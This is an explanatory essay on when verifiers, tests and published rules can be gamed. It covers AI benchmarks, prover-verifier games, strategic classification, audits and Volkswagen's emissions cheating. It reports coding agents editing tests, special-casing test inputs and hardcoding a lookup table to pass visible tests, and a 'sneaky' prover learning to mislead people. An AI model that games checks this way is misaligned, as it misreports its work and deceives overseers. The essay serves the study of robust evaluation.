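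This is a good result for so little extra data, but the four kinds of change were fixed in advance. Pathmanathan and Huang note that generating every possible failure may be infeasible, and they don't claim that their reward model is robust against everything.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a continuous search for errors that a reward model misses. A generator learns to turn correct steps into wrong ones that the reward model still accepts, while the reward model learns to catch them.

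### Unit tests as a target

Programmers check code with unit tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. A coding agent (an AI model that writes, runs and revises programs) can usually read these tests, so they are a public verifier for the claim that a program meets its specification.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made false passes obvious by changing tests so that they contradicted the specification. If the specification implied that a function should return 2 for some input, for instance, the altered test might require 3. They told the models to follow the specification and not to modify the tests. No solution that followed the specification could pass, so every pass came from a shortcut.

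GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76% of such tasks drawn from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software, but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests despite the instruction, while others wrote code that detected the test inputs and treated them differently.

These rates come from tasks that could not be passed honestly, so they don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work. But the agents did take shortcuts nobody asked for, whereas Breitner had not seen any agent exploit bugs in Lean unprompted.

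The instructions made a large difference. On LiveCodeBench problems with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. On the SWE-bench version, a similar change only reduced cheating from 66% to 54%. Zhong and colleagues also tried changing the agents' options:

- Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but the agents also solved fewer honest tasks.
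- Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped agents from editing them, but not from writing code to fit them.
- Letting agents hand a faulty task to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Tests can mislead even when they agree with the specification. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for individual features. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required.

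In one task, an agent had to write a compiler. It wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it worked out the right output for each visible test program and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search software selected programs by their visible score, so it kept the table.

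Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", which seems too broad a term for a program that is merely unfinished. However, someone relying on the visible tests would mistake either kind of program for a working one.

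Adding visible tests that combined features shrank the gap for the database task from 35 percentage points to 9, but widened the gap for the compiler by 25 points.

Another approach is to write new tests after seeing the code. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent compare each passing solution with the task's requirements and write tests for anything that looked wrong. A test counted against a solution only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the task required the behaviour it checked. Of 4,487 solutions that had passed the original tests in five benchmarks, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one new test. The share of all attempts counted as solving their task fell from 50.6% to 33.2%.

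One failed solution was supposed to produce a smaller compressed file. When the file was still too large, the program cut off the end. The official test checked only the length, so it passed a file that nobody could decompress. Many of the other failures were oversights, so 34.4% isn't the rate of cheating.

A forger can't prepare for tests that don't exist yet, so this method has some of the strength of a challenge. The protection weakens if developers reuse the new tests in training, because they then become a fixed target again.

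### Learning from convincing wrong solutions

A prover–verifier game trains the forger and the verifier together. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. The prover was a language model from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier was a smaller model that read a solution and scored how likely it was to be right. The researchers prompted the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky".

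Training went in rounds. The verifier first learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the provers of all earlier rounds. Then the prover trained against it. The software compared each solution's score with the average for solutions to the same problem in the same role, and set the reward as follows:

- If the score was above average by v and the solution suited the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky), the reward was v.
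- If the score was above average by v but the solution didn't suit the role, the reward was −v.
- If the score was average or below, the reward was −1.

The sneaky prover's best forgeries became training examples for the next verifier. In later rounds, the prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that scored as well as right ones. The researchers also trained separate attackers against the finished verifiers, for up to 8,000 steps. After the first round, no attacker could fool verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by computation used in initial training. Verifiers a thousandth of its size could still be fooled until the fourth round after the first.

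The game was meant to help people as well as small verifiers. Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. When the prover was trained only to get right answers, its solutions became long and hard to follow, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. When it was trained with the game, the contractors became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as the original model's, and the prover solved more problems than the original model.

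The sneaky prover improved too. Its mistakes became subtler, and the contractors caught fewer of them in later rounds. The result is from a pilot study with design flaws, but it suggests that the game also produces a model skilled at misleading people who are short on time.

An interactive proof has to be sound against every prover, but Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against provers of the same kind as the helpful one, and they tested it with three kinds of attack. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore treats prover–verifier games mainly as a way to train models whose work is easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues used a single set of fairly easy problems. Their method also needs known answers to train on, so it doesn't yet help where nobody can tell which answers are right.

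Making solutions easier to check also lowered accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the prover from the game solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. They avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and training a second to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. In their test, with smaller models, the solver got 57.0% right and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained with the older game got 22.3%. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check.

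## When publishing a verifier helps and when it hurts

Anyone who runs a verifier has to decide how much of it to publish. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating but also made the agents worse at tasks they could solve honestly. For ciphers, cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that the system should stay secure even if everything except the key is public.

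### What plays the part of the key

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Armies had begun to send far more messages by telegraph, and an enemy who captured a codebook could read everything written with it. A key is short, so users can change it quickly after a leak, whereas replacing a whole cipher means designing a new one and getting it to every user.

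The principle allows secrets but confines them to something small and cheap to replace. Not every verifier has such a thing:

| Verifier | What a forger must not know in advance | Cost of replacing it after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker, code-safety checker or robustness verifier | Nothing, if the verifier is sound | None |
| Digital signature | The signing key | Low |
| Cryptographic proof | The challenge, until the earlier messages are fixed | Almost none |
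| Check of a training record | Which steps the verifier will repeat | Almost none |
| Audit of a company's model | Which queries come from the auditor | Moderate, since new queries must look real |
| Unit tests or benchmark | The test items | High, since someone has to write new ones |
| Judge or reward model | The model's mistakes | Very high, and retraining leaves other mistakes |

Judge and reward models have no equivalent of a cryptographic key. A developer can keep the weights secret, but security then depends on a large secret that is expensive to replace, which Kerckhoffs advised against. Keeping the weights secret also gives weak protection, because attacks refined on one model often work on another.

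### Bug reports and teaching to the test

Publishing a proof checker helps because each repair is permanent. Lean's open kernel let outsiders find the Collatz bug and write independent kernels such as nanoda. De Moura says Lean's developers now also support outside experts who look for further bugs. By contrast, retraining a judge model on a text that fooled it may not prevent the next text from fooling it.

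*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that publishing source code does little by itself to help people contest decisions about themselves. Most people can't read the code, and even experts struggle to predict what a program will do. Back doors went undetected for years in Juniper's network-security products, which experts had reviewed. For a machine-learning system, the code shows how the company trained the model but not the rule it learned. And someone refused a loan can't tell from published code whether the lender ran it on their application.

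However, publishing the code lets a forger search in private for evidence that passes, and people who aren't forging anything may start working for the score. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how American law schools responded to a ranking with a published formula. Some cut their full-time student numbers to raise the median test score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. Tax authorities keep their warning signs secret because evaders who knew the signs would avoid them.

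### Strategic classification

Children tend to do better at school if their parents own many books. A school could use the number of books to choose pupils, but parents who knew the rule could buy books that nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) start from this example in *Strategic Classification* to work out how accurate a published rule can be when everyone adapts to it.

Their model is a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant":

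- The Jury publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects each applicant.
- An applicant with data x can change it to y at a cost c(x, y), which both sides know. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a rejected applicant makes the change only if it leads to acceptance and costs less than 2.
- The Jury's score is the share of applicants who get the right result for their original data.

Suppose the school wants exactly the families with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.05. A family will buy at most 39, because 40 would cost 2. If the school announces that it accepts anyone with more than 100 books, every family with at least 62 gets in. If it requires at least 140 instead, families with 101 or more buy enough to qualify, and those with 100 or fewer buy none. This rule admits exactly the families the school wants, but those who owned between 101 and 139 books had to spend money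 to get a place they already deserved.

This works because the cost of moving from one state to another is simply the difference in what the two states cost. Hardt and colleagues call a cost function separable if it has the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

For such costs, "Strategic Classification" gives an efficient algorithm that learns a rule from labelled examples and comes as close as the designer likes to the best accuracy any rule could achieve. In a test on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, the learned rule beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the spammers' costs were only roughly estimated.

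For general cost functions, even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method can do it. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that no efficient method can always find even a locally optimal rule (roughly, one that no small change would improve), unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

The model also shows why a published judge model is so much weaker than a published proof checker. If every change has a cost below 2, then once a rule accepts anything, it is worthwhile for every applicant to imitate what it accepts, so the rule must accept everybody or nobody. A judge with public weights comes close to this when finding a passing text takes little effort. For a checker of factorisations, the cost of faking a factorisation of a prime is infinite, because a prime has no nontrivial factors.

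### When hiding the rule backfires

Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from past decisions. In Germany, volunteers pooled their data to try to reconstruct the secret SCHUFA credit score.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied what happens when people have to guess. The company uses a rule f that already allows for gaming, like the school's threshold of 140. Applicants see only some past decisions, form an estimate f̂ of the rule, and adapt to that. The company doesn't know what they have guessed. Write err(f, g) for the company's error rate when it applies f and applicants adapt to g. Then:

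price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

If the price is positive, the company would have done better to publish.

Suppose the school's threshold is 140 books, but families guess that it is 130. Those with 101 to 129 books buy enough to reach 130, those with 130 to 139 think they already have enough, and the school rejects them all. The guess was wrong only about collections of 130 to 139 books, but every deserving family that started with fewer than 140 loses its place.

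Ghalme and colleagues give a general condition for this kind of harm. Let E be the set of people whose result depends on whether they adapt to f or to f̂. They prove that everyone in E would be accepted under the published rule and is rejected under the hidden one. Hiding the rule therefore creates an error for each deserving person in E and corrects one for each undeserving person, so:

price of opacity = Pr(E) − 2 × Pr(undeserving people in E)

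The published rule already misclassified those undeserving people, so their share of the population is at most the rule's error rate, err(f, f). Hiding the rule therefore makes the company less accurate whenever Pr(E) > 2 × err(f, f).

An experiment on 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper tested the effect of hiding the decision rule from applicants, using the site's own risk grades as the right answers. Hiding the rule raised the error by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions, and by about 4 points even when they had seen 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the good applicants whom a published rule would have approved were turned down. One user qualified on her true data, but nearly all her contacts in the site's social network had been refused, so she guessed the rule badly, changed her data and was refused.

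Hiding the rule can also help. On artificial data drawn from two overlapping groups, hiding the rule lowered the error no matter how many examples people saw. A company that could predict people's guesses could also learn a rule that accounts for them.

Hiding the rule does harm mainly because deserving applicants need to know it to meet the raised standard. But hiding which steps the verifier will repeat doesn't hurt an honest trainer, because every step in an honest record will pass when repeated.

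### A known lottery between two rules

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service shouldn't know which part of a subject the examiners would test, so that they would study all of it. Ederer and colleagues turned this idea into a model of an employer who pays someone to do two tasks. It has three important assumptions:

- The worker knows which task is easier for them, and the employer doesn't.
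- The worker dislikes risk.
- The employer gains most when the worker puts effort into both tasks.

Suppose the worker has ten hours and both tasks pay 2 an hour. The worker spends all ten on the easier task. Now suppose the employer announces that a coin flip after the work is done will decide which task pays 3 an hour and which pays 1. Ten hours on a single task will earn either 30 or 10, while five hours on each will earn 20. The average is 20 either way, so a worker who dislikes risk has a reason to divide the time.

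Ederer and colleagues consider pay that rises in proportion to measured performance. They prove that no published formula of this kind, or menu of such formulas, gets both types of worker to put effort into both tasks. The coin flip can, but it exposes the worker to more risk, which the employer has to pay for. Some published formula is better if the worker has no private knowledge, if the worker is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer has little need for balance. The coin flip beats every published formula in limiting cases, such as when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when the worker is very cautious and the employer can measure performance accurately.

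The employer hides very little in this scheme, because the worker knows both formulas and the odds. But the scheme works only on people who dislike risk. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward, so for a model in training, choosing between two graders by coin flip has the same effect as averaging their scores.

### Random checks and what makes them work

Random checks also publish the procedure and hide only the draw, but they don't depend on the forger's attitude to risk. Suppose a training record has 1,000 steps, of which 50 are false, and the verifier repeats 60 steps chosen at random. Each choice misses the false steps with probability 0.95, so all 60 miss them with probability

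0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

The verifier therefore catches the forger about 95% of the time, or 96% if it chooses 60 different steps. This holds even if the forger knows the whole procedure, including the number 60. But a forger who knows which steps the verifier will check can avoid detection by putting all the false ones among the other 940. Fang and colleagues pointed out that the public selection rule in proof-of-learning allowed this.

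The method is much weaker against a forger who needs only a few false steps. Sixty checks catch a single false step 6% of the time, and at least one of five false steps 27% of the time. Retries also weaken the method, because a forger who can submit a new record with 50 false steps after every failure has more than a one-in-three chance of passing within ten attempts. Failing a check therefore has to carry a penalty.

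Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, calculate how much. They add audits and penalties to strategic classification. Let D be what an applicant saves by faking instead of taking the best honest course, p the chance of detection, and Δ the difference in value between being accepted and being caught. Faking doesn't pay if

p × Δ ≥ D

In their example, an applicant can reach a lender's threshold by inflating a report of their assets, at a cost of 0.2, or by earning a genuine credential, at a cost of 0.6, so D = 0.4. With Δ = 2, a 5% chance of detection is too low to deter faking, but 20% is enough. At 20%, the lender can keep using the asset report, which is informative when applicants fill it in honestly. Without audits, the lender might have to ignore the report.

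The model assumes that applicants know p and Δ, so the lender gains by publishing them. A small p with a harsh penalty deters faking as much as a large p with a mild one, but the two have different effects on honest people whom an audit wrongly accuses. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers harsh penalties and little detection, while mild penalties and more detection are better for society. A penalty does little to deter an anonymous prover who can return under another name, so checks on such provers need a high chance of detection.

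### Committing to the rule and to the draw

Random selection also lets a tax agency cheat, because any taxpayer it names could have come from an honest draw. Kroll and colleagues warn that a corrupt official could rerun the software until it produced the desired name. Publishing the source code doesn't prevent this, and a computer can make millions of draws in minutes.

They propose designing such systems so that the public can confirm four things:

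- The agency applied the same rule in every case.
- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs for a case would reach the same decision.
- No interested party controlled the random numbers.

An agency can prove that it followed a rule without revealing the rule. It publishes a cryptographic commitment to the rule in advance, then gives a zero-knowledge proof that each decision followed the committed rule. Kroll and colleagues apply these ideas to the US diversity visa lottery, where applicants currently have to trust the government's draw. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* uses similar tools for government access to encrypted data, where the rules for granting access may be secret.

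For a training record, the steps to check must be drawn after the trainer's commitment, and the auditor must not control the draw either. Each side can commit to a random number at the start, and a hash of the two numbers then selects the steps, much as in ExpProof.

These methods show that the agency followed its rule but not that the rule is any good, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge.

### How a hidden test set leaks

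Exams with new questions each year follow the same pattern, because the syllabus is public but the questions stay hidden until the exam. The examiners can release the questions afterwards, so candidates can dispute the marking without learning what will come up next year. But writing new questions is expensive, and many organisers reuse one hidden test set. Every score they release then reveals a little about the answers. If two submissions to a yes-or-no test differ in a single answer, comparing their scores shows which answer was right.

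Honest people can exploit such leaks without noticing. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst trying to predict random labels. Each of 20,000 examples had 10,000 random attributes, so no method could be expected to label new examples correctly more than half the time. Half of the examples were for training, and the other half, the holdout, were for testing. The analyst chose attributes that appeared to correlate with the label in both halves and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout was over 63%, because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the attributes and it was no longer a fair test.

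Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout data. It compares a classifier's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the holdout. If the two are close, the program tells the analyst only that they are close. If they are far apart, it gives the analyst the holdout accuracy with random noise added. It stops answering after it has given a fixed number of these noisy results.

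Most answers therefore reveal almost nothing about the holdout. The number of questions Thresholdout can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as only a limited number of them expose a large gap. In the coin-flip experiment, the accuracy Thresholdout reported was off by at most about 0.04.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for machine-learning competitions. The leaderboard shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin η, and otherwise repeats the old one. Since error rates lie between 0 and 1, a team can improve by η only about 1/η times, however often it submits. With k submissions and n hidden examples, the error in the best score shown is at most of the order of

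(log k / n)^(1/3)

Kaggle, which runs machine-learning competitions, rounded its scores and limited how often teams could submit. Blum and Hardt calculate that the possible error under this method grows with √k, where k is the number of submissions. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies √k by 10, but it multiplies the error bound of their own method, the Ladder, by only 1.26.

A cheat might open many accounts to collect more scores. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the Ladder needs hidden data in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a variant that keeps a separate record for each place on the leaderboard instead of each team. This variant works without knowing who owns which account.

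Thresholdout and the Ladder keep the score on the hidden items close to the score on new items of the same kind. They don't help if the grader has a weakness that applies to every item. For example, the null model's constant answer won on questions its makers had never seen.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

A public, predictable test can be easier to cheat, as Volkswagen's diesel cars showed. Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and then turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

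Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The US Environmental Protection Agency made the cheating public in September 2015. Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have had to pass tests both on public roads and in the laboratory.

The emissions limits had always been public, and manufacturers needed to know them. The weakness was that a car could detect when it was being tested. Slack and colleagues exploited the same weakness in explanation tools by building classifiers that detected the tools' artificial queries and behaved differently on them.

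A road test is harder for a car's software to recognise than a laboratory test because traffic, weather and route vary, but that variation also makes the results less exact. The EU at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later 1.43 times, partly because portable equipment is less precise. It also published the ranges of temperature and altitude in which the road test applies, so a manufacturer could still design a car that polluted more outside them. Regulators can reduce that risk by testing some cars under conditions they haven't announced.

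### Secret evaluations of AI models

Developers and evaluators of AI models disagree about how much of a test to keep secret. In *SpecBench*, a compiler passed nearly every visible test but none of the hidden ones, which is a good reason to keep part of a test hidden.

Hidden tests raise the problem of who gets to see them. FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, drew criticism in January 2025 because OpenAI had funded it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI's competitors did not have that access. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had trained on the problems.

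Private attempts can also distort a public ranking. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta had tested 27 private models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good models each receive a rating with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. A company that publishes only that rating gains those points without improving anything.

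The main argument for secret evaluations is that developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. For some subjects, such as weapons, publishing the questions could be dangerous in itself. Kroll and colleagues make a similar case for keeping parts of tax audits and airport screening secret.

Opponents of secret tests can reply that outsiders cannot find the mistakes in them. Yao and colleagues could expose false passes in coding benchmarks only because they had access to the tasks and the reference solutions. A faulty secret benchmark could mislead people for years. Secret tests also leak, and the evaluator may not notice.

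The argument for secrecy is convincing for test items that evaluators still plan to use, but not for the rest of the evaluation. An evaluator can publish the grading method, the way it chooses items and the number of attempts each developer made. It can also commit to the items before a developer submits a model, so that it can't swap them after seeing the results, and release them after retiring them. Releasing items costs money, because someone has to keep writing replacements, and it makes scores from different years harder to compare. If the items are too dangerous ever to publish, independent reviewers with access to them have to check them for mistakes, because the public can't.
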